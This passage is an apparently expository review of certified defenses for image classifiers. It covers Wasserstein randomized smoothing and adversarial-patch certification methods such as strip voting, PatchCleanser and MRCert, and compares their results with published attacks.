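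As with Gaussian noise, the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Levine and Feizi adapted the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues. They used 1,000 copies to pick the top class and 10,000 more to bound its vote share at 95% confidence. Even if the classifier assigns all 10,000 copies to the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/10,000), or 0.9997, and the radius is 2.03σ. The maximum radius is thus 0.020 for σ = 0.01 and 0.0101 for σ = 0.005. The second figure equals the median that Levine and Feizi report for that setting on MNIST, so the sample size limited the radius for at least half of the images. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum to only 2.6σ.

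The formula is also looser than necessary. The top class stays ahead as long as the other classes' combined share is below one half, which is guaranteed when (1 − p)e^(√2ρ/σ) is below one half. Solving this for the radius, and again dividing by √2, gives (σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))). In the example, this radius is 0.023, which is 74% larger for the same votes. Teng and colleagues published a tighter l_1 bound for Laplace noise in 2020. For ordinary l_1 attacks of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 60.4% certified accuracy with Teng's bound and 55.7% with Lecuyer's. Since the flow argument works with any l_1 certificate for independent noise on each coordinate, a defender could substitute the better bound without retraining.

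### Results on digits and photographs

Levine and Feizi trained the base classifiers on noisy images, using the same network designs as Wong and colleagues. For comparison they also smoothed with independent Laplace noise on every pixel. Brightness that moves leaves one pixel and arrives in another, so the l_1 change in the pixel values is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. Half of an ordinary l_1 radius is therefore a valid, if crude, Wasserstein certificate. The MNIST results were:

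| σ | Accuracy with flow noise | Median certified radius with flow noise | Accuracy with pixel noise | Median certified radius with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

At their best settings, flow noise certifies a radius of 0.0132, about twice the 0.0062 that pixel noise certifies. With equal σ and equal vote shares, the formulas make the flow-noise radius √2 times as large. The rest of the gain comes from the base classifier, which is more accurate under flow noise. At σ = 0.01, it classified 95.0% of single noisy copies correctly, compared with 89.3% under pixel noise.

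Levine and Feizi offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the classifier relies on the total brightness of a square region k pixels wide, for instance to tell whether part of a digit passes through it. Independent pixel noise adds k² random numbers to that total, so its variance is k²σ². Flow noise inside the square moves brightness around without changing the total. Only the 4k flows across the edge change it, so the variance is 4kσ². For a square 10 pixels wide, the variance is 40σ² with flow noise and 100σ² with pixel noise.

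The advantage reverses for small regions. An interior pixel receives flow noise from four sides, with a variance of 4σ², while pixel noise gives it a variance of only σ². The two variances are equal for a square four pixels wide. Flow noise therefore makes the finest details noisier but preserves larger shapes, which suits recognizing digits.

On CIFAR-10, the best median certified radius was 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002. At that noise level, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary network. In a uniformly mid-gray image of this size, this radius would cover an attacker who moves a total of about 87 brightness levels by one pixel, such as one level in each of 87 places. Doubling σ from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raised the median only from 0.000179 to 0.000223, and adding more noise lowered it.

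### Measured robustness and stronger attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier with the method of Wong and colleagues. On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about 100 times the median certified radius. The smoothed classifier was more accurate under small attacks than every other defense they compared, but adversarial training did better under large ones. Adversarial training was also more robust on CIFAR-10.

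The gap of two orders of magnitude reflects the attack as much as the certificate. On MNIST the attack starts with an allowed distance of 0.3 and increases that distance until it succeeds, so the smallest value it could have recorded was already 23 times the median certificate. The attack also searched poorly within the allowed distance. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found that its altered images often used less than half of that distance.

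Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the approximate search for the nearest permitted image with an exact one. They compared their attack with the original, at its original settings, on undefended networks:

| Data set and distance | Accuracy under the 2019 attack | Accuracy under the 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 1.4% |
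| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 3.4% |

These results make the certified radii look less trivial. An attack at distance 0.001, less than five times the median CIFAR-10 certificate, fools an undefended network on most images. The results don't measure how much accuracy the smoothed classifier would lose to the new attack.

Adversarial training also compares less well with certification when the attacks are stronger. Hu and colleagues attacked the MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. At a distance of about 0.26, the classifier's accuracy was 91% under the 2019 attack and 8% under the new one. Adversarial training with a stronger attack recovers some of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at distance 0.005, Wu and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy this way, compared with 41.2% for a classifier trained on the older attack.

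### Changes that the distance misses

The distance between two images is computed after dividing each by its total brightness, so an attacker can dim an image and stay at distance zero from the original. When Hu and colleagues divided every pixel value in the MNIST test set by 30, the adversarially trained classifier of Wong and colleagues misclassified 86% of the images. Levine and Feizi's certificate applies to normalized images, so it covers dimming only if the deployed system rescales each image to the same total brightness before adding noise. Even then, rounding may already have removed detail from the dimmed image file. Hu and colleagues ruled out dimming attacks by requiring the attacker to keep the total brightness the same and every pixel within its valid range.

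The second requirement also affects how researchers measure attacks. Earlier attack code cut off pixel values above 1 or below 0 at the end of each step, which changes the image again and can push it outside the permitted distance. Hu and colleagues found that stronger attacks exceeded that distance by 50% on average. Wu and colleagues instead correct the finished image so that it meets both limits. On MNIST at distance 0.1, this correction raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 42.6% to 63.4%. The classifier's accuracy without an attack is 98.9%, so invalid images had caused more than a third of the measured drop.

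For color images, the attacker may move brightness between pixels only within the same red, green or blue channel. Levine and Feizi add independent flow noise to each channel, and their proof assumes that each channel's total stays fixed. The threat model therefore excludes tinting an image or recoloring an object from red to blue, even if the change looks slight. This restriction follows the attack of Wong and colleagues, which also did not move brightness between channels.

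Slight shifts and rotations helped motivate the Wasserstein distance, but they change an image by much more than the certificates cover. On MNIST, Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.0 for a shift by 5% of the image width, which is about 76 times the median certificate. The average was 0.5 for a rotation by 5 degrees (about 38 times the median certificate) and 0.3 for a blur with a filter three pixels wide (about 23 times).

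Hu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training against Wasserstein attacks also helps with such natural changes. It made a clear difference only for blurred CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy under the mildest blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. On MNIST digits shifted by 10% of the width, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 82.3%. A shift moves all the brightness in the same direction, but a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain it also contains many unrelated rearrangements, and the classifier has to withstand them all. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the threat model to smooth movements, but they found no efficient way to do so. A defender mainly worried about shifts and rotations can certify robustness to those directly. *GSmooth* (2022) describes two earlier extensions of randomized smoothing that do this by randomizing the transformation instead of the pixels.

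### Heartbeat signals and a certificate without sampling

Measurements over time form a single row of numbers, so the one-dimensional argument applies. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, built an attack on classifiers of electrocardiograms and tested Wasserstein smoothing as a defense. The attack changed up to 62% of the answers on one data set and 100% on another. Smoothing restored some accuracy on successfully attacked signals when the attack was small, but the benefit leveled off at a distance of about 0.06. When the attack could also change individual values by up to 0.2, smoothing restored very little accuracy at any distance.

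The certified results in the same test need caution because the evaluation averaged the classifier's scores over only 100 noisy copies and gave no confidence bound. With σ = 0.01, certified accuracy was close to 100% at very small radii, fell as the radius grew, and then stayed level beyond 0.1. For a radius of 0.1, the formula for a one-dimensional signal requires a vote share within about one trillionth of 1. Even if all 100 copies had voted for the same class, a 95% lower bound on the vote share would have been 0.97, enough for a radius of about 0.012. Certificates beyond that radius depend on treating an estimate from 100 copies as the true value.

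Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, used the same flows without adding noise. Turning flows into an image takes only addition and subtraction, so a developer can merge this step into the first layer of a neural network to get an equivalent network that takes flows as its input. Existing programs that certify networks against l_1 changes can then produce a Wasserstein certificate with no sampling error.

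Most lists of flows produce impossible images with negative pixels, and excluding these improves the certificate by leaving less for the program to check. In an example with a linear classifier, this made the certified radius about 1.6 times as large. The choice of reference image also affects how tight the program's answer is, so Wegel and colleagues tried six references for each digit and kept the largest radius.

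On MNIST, a three-layer network certified this way had radii about four times those of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy, around 98%. The comparison used 100 digits and one certification program, whose results worsen rapidly as networks get deeper. Smoothing is still better for deep networks because it needs only one ordinary run of the classifier per noisy copy.

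## Certifying an image classifier against adversarial patches

The patch defense that Levine and Feizi published in 2020 classifies an image many times, each time from one small part of it, and takes a vote. A patch of a given size overlaps only some of those parts, so it can change only some of the votes. If the winning class leads by a wide enough margin, no patch of that size can change the predicted class.

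### Why a square patch is a useful model of a sticker

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker designed to make image classifiers output "toaster". When they placed it on a table next to a banana, an ImageNet network's output changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. They had optimized the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker can use it in a new scene. The sticker is easy to see, but many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who notice it might think it is art rather than an attack.

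Traffic signs are the usual example of what could go wrong. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier then gave the label they wanted for every laboratory photograph and for 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *LaVAN* (2018) describes patches that produce whatever label the attacker chooses while covering 2% of an image's pixels and none of the main object.

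In the patch threat model, the attacker controls all pixels in one m × m square anywhere in the image. The defender doesn't need to model ink, lighting or camera angle, because the threat model already allows any pixel values inside the square. A certificate for the square also covers a sticker of any other shape that fits inside it. Researchers still test patch defenses on traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) retrained a classifier for a later defense and raised certified accuracy on German signs from 4.8% to 60.0%.

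### The first certified defense

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, most of them also at Maryland, began *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) by breaking two defenses that try to find and suppress the patch. One of these weakens areas where neighboring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do inside an adversarial patch. With a 42 × 42 patch in a corner of an ImageNet picture, its accuracy was 78% against an attack that ignored the weakening step, but 14% against one that took it into account. The other defense's accuracy dropped from 56% to 13%.

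Their own defense computes the layer-by-layer ranges described in the previous section for one patch location at a time. Each pixel inside the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside has its known value. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 0.5 times an outside pixel minus 2 times an inside pixel. If the outside pixel is 0.6, the result must lie between −1.7 and 0.3. Carrying these ranges through to the last layer gives limits on the class scores. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, no patch at that location can succeed. The program repeats this check for all 784 possible locations of a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

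These limits are usually loose, because the calculation lets every number reach its extreme at once, even when no single patch could cause that. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to have good worst-case scores. Training on all patch locations would have taken almost 15 days for their largest CIFAR-10 network, but training on 20 random locations per image took 15.4 hours. The final check still covered all locations, so the certificates were valid. This network certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches and had a clean accuracy of 47.8%.

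Chiang and colleagues also ran the check for patches of other shapes with about the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 30.1% for a diamond, 29.0% for a straight line and 25.1% for the worst rectangle, although training had used only squares. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 32.4% for a line of 25 pixels, compared with 59.7% for a square. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, where a 42 × 42 patch has 66,564 possible locations in a 299 × 299 image.

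### Why adjacent pixels are better than scattered ones

An m × m patch attack changes at most m² pixels, so the group's earlier certificate for sparse attacks, randomized ablation, applies to it. But for a 5 × 5 patch, that certificate also covers attacks on any 25 pixels scattered over the whole image, and this extra coverage lowers the accuracy it can certify. Its best certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches was 7.6% on MNIST and 13.3% on CIFAR-10.

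Levine and Feizi show the remedy on an image of 8 × 8 pixels with a 3 × 3 patch. Suppose each run of the base classifier uses four pixels. If they are scattered at random, the probability that at least one lies in the patch is

1 − C(55, 4)/C(64, 4) ≈ 0.463.

If the four pixels form a 2 × 2 block, the block overlaps the patch in 16 of its 64 possible positions, so the probability of overlap is only 0.25. An overlapping block often contains several attacked pixels, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee further, because the proof already assumes that one attacked pixel is enough to change the vote. With two classes, the winner needs more than 96.3% of the votes to be certified in the scattered case and more than 75% in the block case.

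The advantage is larger at realistic sizes. On a CIFAR-10 image with a 5 × 5 patch, 25 scattered pixels include an attacked one with probability 0.46. A vertical strip four pixels wide gives the base classifier 128 pixels, about five times as many, but overlaps the patch with probability only 0.25.

### Structured ablation step by step

Levine and Feizi call the method structured ablation. It works as follows:

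1. Choose what to keep, either a square block of s × s pixels or a vertical strip that is s pixels wide and as tall as the image.
2. Train the base classifier on images that show only one randomly placed block or strip. All other pixels carry the same "no information" marker as in randomized ablation, now with two numbers for each color channel.
3. To classify a new image, make one ablated copy for every possible position. An image w pixels wide and h pixels tall has w strips or w × h blocks. A strip that would run past the right edge continues at the left edge.
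4. Run the base classifier on every copy. It votes for each class whose score is at least a threshold θ, so one copy can produce no vote, one vote or several.
5. Count the votes and return the class with the most. In a tie, the class that comes first in the list of classes wins.
6. Compare the vote gap with twice the number of copies that a patch can affect. If the gap is at least that large, and the runner-up would not win a tie, the answer is certified.

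### The two theorems

Let n_c(x) be the number of votes for class c on image x. For any other class c′, let t be 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise.

- **Blocks:** if n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + t + 2(m + s − 1)² for every other class c′, no m × m patch can change the answer from c.
- **Strips:** if n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + t + 2(m + s − 1) for every other class c′, no m × m patch can change the answer from c.

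The proof for strips only requires counting:

1. Say the patch occupies pixel columns i to i + m − 1. A strip that starts at column x occupies columns x to x + s − 1.
2. The two overlap only if x is at least i − s + 1 and at most i + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 starting positions. Near an edge, some of these strips wrap around to the other side, but their number stays the same.
3. For every other strip, the ablated copies of the clean and attacked images are identical, so the base classifier casts the same votes.
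4. The attack can therefore take at most m + s − 1 votes from class c and give at most m + s − 1 to a rival. The gap shrinks by at most 2(m + s − 1), which leaves c ahead, or level with a rival that loses ties.

For blocks, the same argument applies horizontally and vertically, so up to (m + s − 1)² blocks overlap the patch.

The proof for strips does not depend on the height of the patch, so a certificate for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 also covers an attacker who controls a band 5 pixels wide and 32 pixels tall, or several stickers within that band. It does not cover wider stickers, however short they are. A sticker 10 pixels wide and 2 tall requires a certificate for 10 × 10 patches.

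One conference reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper objected that both theorems were simple counting arguments and saw no technical contribution. The meta-reviewer agreed that the idea was not technically deep, but favored publication because the results were strong and the approach might work in other areas.

### A worked example on CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so there are 32 strips. Suppose each strip is four pixels wide and the patch is 5 × 5. If the patch covers columns 10 to 14, it overlaps the eight strips that start at columns 7 to 14. The winning class then needs a lead of 16 votes, or 17 if the runner-up would win a tie.

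Suppose the winner has 25 votes, the runner-up has 6, and one strip produces no vote. The lead is 19. The same votes can be checked against patches of any size:

| Patch | Strips affected | Lead needed | Worst possible vote after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 8 | 16 | 17 to 14 |
| 6 × 6 | 9 | 18 | 16 to 15 |
| 7 × 7 | 10 | 20 | 15 to 16 |

The largest certified patch is 6 × 6. An attack with a 7 × 7 patch might still fail, since a single patch would have to switch the votes of all ten affected strips from the winner to the runner-up. With strips of this width, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a patch more than 13 pixels wide.

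### Choosing the width of the strips

Wider strips make the base classifier more accurate, but more of them overlap the patch. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off for 5 × 5 patches on validation sets of 5,000 images. With θ = 0.3, the results included:

| Strip width | MNIST: clean | MNIST: certified | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 47.8% | 72.6% | 50.9% |
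| 2 | 96.8% | 53.2% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 33.0% | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 21.5% | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 90.7% | 52.9% |

Certified accuracy is less sensitive to the width on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width from four to eight raises clean accuracy by almost 7 points and lowers certified accuracy by about 5, which some users would accept. On MNIST, going from two to four lowers certified accuracy by 20 points.

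The base classifier has to use the same width in training and in operation, so each width needs its own network. But the best width hardly changed with patch size, and the votes don't depend on patch size, so one trained network can certify each image against the largest patch its votes allow.

### Blocks or strips

Strips certified more validation images than blocks on both data sets. The difference was large on MNIST, 53.2% against 44.0%, but small on CIFAR-10, where strips certified 58.1% and the best blocks, which were 12 pixels wide, certified 56.1%. The CIFAR-10 blocks did worse even though each contains 144 pixels, compared with 128 in a four-pixel strip, and a 5 × 5 patch overlaps the same fraction of each: a quarter of the possible strips, and 256 of the 1,024 possible blocks.

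In a reply to reviewers that NeurIPS published, Levine and Feizi speculate that a strip crosses more varied parts of the picture than a block does. This fits the result above, where the strip did better with fewer pixels. Direction also matters, at least for digits, as horizontal strips certified 45.3% on MNIST. Keeping two separate 4 × 4 blocks certified 43.4%, almost as much as the best single block, and keeping two strips did clearly worse than keeping one.

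Blocks also take far more computation than strips. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.17 GPU-seconds with blocks and 0.006 with strips. For a 224 × 224 image, strips require 224 runs of the base classifier and blocks require 50,176 (*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, 2021).

### Letting the base classifier abstain

The threshold θ matters when many parts of an image are empty. For example, an MNIST digit has 28 strips, each two pixels wide, and with a 5 × 5 patch the winning class needs a lead of 12. Suppose 16 strips cross the digit and produce correct votes, while the other 12 are black. If the base classifier must always pick a class, the 12 black strips might all count for the same wrong digit, which would cut the lead to 4 and make the certificate fail. If black strips produce no vote, the lead is 16 and the image is certified.

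On MNIST, forcing one vote per strip gave at best 22.2% certified accuracy, compared with 53.2% with the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold raised certified accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.1%, probably because a strip of a photograph always contains some information. Varying the threshold θ between 0.2 and 0.4 made little difference there.

Letting each strip vote for several classes is meant for data sets with many classes. A strip of an ImageNet photograph may not show enough to tell two breeds of dog apart, but the correct breed can still build up a lead over each of the others if it is usually among the votes.

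### Counting every case instead of sampling

When randomized ablation keeps 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, there are about 4 × 10⁷³ possible selections, so it has to rely on samples. There are only 32 strips, so the program can evaluate all of them, which makes the certificate exact.

To measure the benefit, Levine and Feizi also ran a version that drew strips at random, with the same sample sizes and confidence level as for Wasserstein smoothing. At the best width for each version, and with one vote per strip, certified accuracy was:

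| | Random sampling | Full count |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Sampling error explains only part of this difference. The sampling procedure, taken from Gaussian smoothing, counts every vote the winner doesn't get as a vote for a single rival, so for four-pixel strips and a 5 × 5 patch it requires more than 75% of the votes. A full count needs only a large enough lead over each actual rival. If the winner has 18 of 32 votes and no other class has more than 2, the lead is at least 16, and the full count can certify the image even though the sampling procedure couldn't with any number of samples. Abstaining doesn't help under the sampling procedure, because an abstention would count as a vote for the rival.

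### Results compared with interval bounds

Levine and Feizi reported final results on 5,000 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 for ImageNet. Clean accuracy is in brackets:

| Data set and patch | Certified by Chiang and colleagues | Certified by Levine and Feizi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | no result | 13.9% (44.6%) |

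On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy nearly doubled and clean accuracy rose by 36 points. Much of this gain comes from the choice of network. Interval bounds limited Chiang and colleagues to small networks trained for the purpose, while structured ablation could use ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with a few extra input channels.

The older method certified more on MNIST. Its 60.4% is an average over three networks, the best of which reached 62.0%. Interval bounds suit small networks, which are good enough for digits, while a strip two pixels wide often fits several digits. Chiang and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they adapted their method to scattered pixels and compared it with randomized ablation. For attacks on ten pixels, interval bounds certified 86.8% on MNIST and ablation 29.2%, but on CIFAR-10 ablation certified 45.0% and interval bounds 25.6%.

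The ImageNet result was the first patch certificate at that scale. With strips 25 pixels wide, a 42-pixel patch overlaps 66 of 299 strips, so the winning class needs a lead of 132 votes. Fewer than one in three correctly classified images had that lead. The certified accuracy of 13.9% is about the same as the 14% that the leading practical defense kept under the attack by Chiang and colleagues, but only the 13.9% is guaranteed. The practical defense had higher clean accuracy, at 71%, and a reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper considered their method impractical because of this gap. Later defenses did much better. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares defenses against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture and reports 14.0% for Levine and Feizi's method and 62.1% for one of its successors.

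ImageNet is difficult partly because it has 1,000 classes. In their reply published by NeurIPS, Levine and Feizi added a test on aerial photographs with a similar resolution but only 45 classes. With the ImageNet settings unchanged, the method certified 52% of images against 42 × 42 patches. Its clean accuracy was 80%, compared with 93% for an undefended classifier.

### Computing costs

Training took about 1 GPU-hour for MNIST and 2.5 for CIFAR-10. For the interval method, Levine and Feizi give 8.4 and 15.4 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU. The 8.4 figure is probably too low, because the training times that Chiang and colleagues list for the three MNIST networks average 33.6 hours, exactly four times as much, and they trained these networks on four GPUs at once.

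Certifying an image takes one run of the base classifier per strip, and the same runs produce the classification. An ImageNet image requires 299 runs, which took about 2.5 GPU-seconds. Random sampling typically requires 10,000 runs or more, while an ordinary classifier requires only one.

### Tests with actual attacks

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy under the worst possible patch lies between the certified 57.6% and the clean 83.8%, and an attack can narrow that range. Each vote is all or nothing, so small pixel changes usually leave the count unchanged and give the attacker no gradient to follow. Levine and Feizi therefore attacked a smooth substitute, the average of the base classifier's scores over all strips, and checked after each step whether the real vote had changed. They ran the attack on 500 images, using 80 random starting points with 150 steps each. The defended classifier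 was much more accurate under this attack than an undefended one, and no attack contradicted a certificate.

Another test used the aerial photographs, with patches covering up to a quarter of the picture, far larger than the certified size. The defended classifier kept 66% accuracy and the undefended one 23%. The attacker computed these patches without access to either classifier, so an attack designed against the strip-based classifier could lower its accuracy further.

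Levine and Feizi also tested the CIFAR-10 classifier against small changes to every pixel, measured by the l_∞ norm. The vote offers no guarantee against such an attack, which reaches all 32 strips at once. Under this attack, the defended classifier was moderately less accurate than the undefended network.

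## Choosing a later patch defense and comparing it with physical attacks

Someone protecting an image classifier against stickers today would normally start with PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image and works with any classifier. It certifies 62% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 14% for Levine and Feizi's strip voting. Other defenses suit a system that must classify images within milliseconds, one that can refer doubtful images to a person, or one that needs a certificate for each image it receives.

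### How the later defenses work

PatchGuard (2021), from a group at Princeton, limits how many of the network's internal features a patch can affect. Each feature depends only on a small region of the image, called its receptive field. If the fields are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most a 6 × 6 block of features. To score a class, PatchGuard removes the block of that size with the most evidence for the class, then adds up the rest. This step discards strong false evidence packed into the patch. The small fields also prevent any feature from combining distant parts of an object, which keeps clean accuracy at about 55%.

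Smoothed ViT, the defense in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, keeps the strip voting but replaces the base classifier with a vision transformer. The transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. The defense drops the tokens of blank tiles. With 16-pixel tiles and a strip 19 pixels wide, the transformer usually processes only 28 of the 196 tokens in a 224 × 224 image. Transformers also classify strips better than older networks because every token can exchange information with every other from the first layer. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size raised certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image from 18.3% to 31.6%.

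Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, leave the classifier as it is and try to hide the patch. For a 32 × 32 patch they use 36 overlapping masks of 64 × 64 pixels, placed so that the patch always lies completely inside at least one of them. The method, called double masking, runs as follows:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
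2. Otherwise, take each copy whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

A clean image is certified if the classifier is right under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 cases in all. For a certified image, step 1 cannot return a wrong answer, because the copy whose mask hides the patch gives the right one. A wrong minority answer fails step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the copy that hides the patch is in the minority and passes step 2, so the program returns the right answer before reaching step 3.

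### Accuracy and speed on ImageNet

All rows below are for a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture, which covers about 2% of the pixels. The first two rows are of historical interest only.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image, one at a time | Time per image, in batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting (2020) | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms | 146 ms |
| PatchGuard (2021) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms | 3 ms |
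| Smoothed ViT, all strips | 69.3% | 38.3% | – | 31 ms |
| Smoothed ViT, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | – | 3 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms | – |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms | – |

The two time columns come from different hardware, so they are not comparable. Strip voting appears in both, and its times differ by a factor of more than 30.

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy. Its own clean accuracy is less than one percentage point below the 84.8% that the same transformer reaches without a defense. Using only four masks makes it much faster, but each mask must then be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. *PatchCURE* (2023) saves time by masking a network's intermediate features instead of the image's pixels, so the early layers run only once.

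The classifier must still recognize an object when two masks cover parts of it, and ordinary training may not teach it to. Saxena and colleagues show this on traffic signs. Their normally trained network had an error rate of about 3% with a single mask near the edge, but 50% to 59% with a mask over the center. A 30 sign looks like an 80 sign when its digits are hidden, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. Against actual patches, PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate than no defense (74.6% against 76.6%). Training the network on masked images raised PatchCleanser's accuracy to 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended classifier, so patches that target the whole defense could lower accuracy further.

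On ImageNet, *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) trains the classifier with masks placed where they most degrade its predictions. Lyu and colleagues report that it reaches 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy. For their own defense, CertMask (2025), they report 75.5% certified accuracy, the highest recent figure for a 2% patch, but their theorems prove only that the masks cover the patch, which isn't enough to support that figure. CertMask uses one round of masking, with every possible patch hidden in six copies of the image. If the copies disagree and some class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. The right class gets six votes from the copies that hide the patch, but if the attack also fails on one copy where part of the patch is visible, the right class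 has seven. No class then has exactly six, so CertMask returns the attacker's class, which has the majority. The 64.9% is therefore a safer benchmark than the 75.5%.

### Recovery and detection

All the figures so far are for recovery, meaning the system still returns the right answer under attack. Detection guarantees only that the system raises an alarm whenever a patch causes a wrong answer. An attacker can still force an alarm every time, which is acceptable at a guarded checkpoint but not in a driverless car.

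Detection is easier to certify because one round of masking is enough. The simplest detector raises an alarm unless the classifier gives every one-mask copy the same label as the unmasked image. If the classifier labels all the one-mask copies of a clean image correctly, no patch can cause an error without raising the alarm, because the copy whose mask covers the patch will still get the correct label.

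Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, and it certified 69.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. Their detector, HiCert, also raises an alarm when the classifier is unsure about any masked copy. It can therefore certify a clean image even if the classifier mislabels some masked copies, as long as it has low confidence in those wrong labels. HiCert certified 82.0% of the images, almost all of the 82.5% that the classifier gets right.

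That number has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, because a detector that always raises an alarm would certify every image and be useless. HiCert raised an alarm on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier got right, compared with 16.0% for the simple rule. The share of images that were correct, certified and free of alarms was 42.4% for HiCert and 69.3% for the simple rule. HiCert offers more protection on the remaining images. An actual attack got past the simple rule on more than a quarter of the ImageNet images tested, and past HiCert on fewer than a fifth. HiCert makes sense where a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

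### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image with a known label. A developer can use it to measure what share of a test set is safe, but a deployed system receives images that may already contain a patch. An image whose patch has fooled the classifier can never pass the same check, because the classifier's answer changes when a mask covers the patch.

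Strip voting doesn't have this problem. If the winning class has a large enough lead on the received image, no single patch could have changed the winner, so the original image must have had the same winner. But the attack may already have reduced the lead. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, an attacker can cut it by up to 100, out of 224 total votes. The lead on the clean image must therefore be about 200 to guarantee that every attacked version can still be certified.

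Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, make this kind of certificate possible with masks. Their method separates two cases:

- **The image looks clean.** If all two-mask copies agree with the unmasked answer, MRCert returns that answer. It issues a certificate if all three-mask copies agree as well.
- **The image looks patched.** MRCert searches for one mask whose answer stays the same under any two further masks, and returns that answer. It issues a certificate if some mask's answer survives any three further masks.

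The extra masks rule out that a second patch produced the agreement. If a clean image keeps its answer under every set of four masks, each of its patched versions is guaranteed to get both the right answer and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such an image round-trip certified. Their results for clean ImageNet images were:

| Patch and defense | Clean accuracy | Certified | Round-trip certified |
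|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 × 16, PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16, MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32, voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 × 32, PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32, MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

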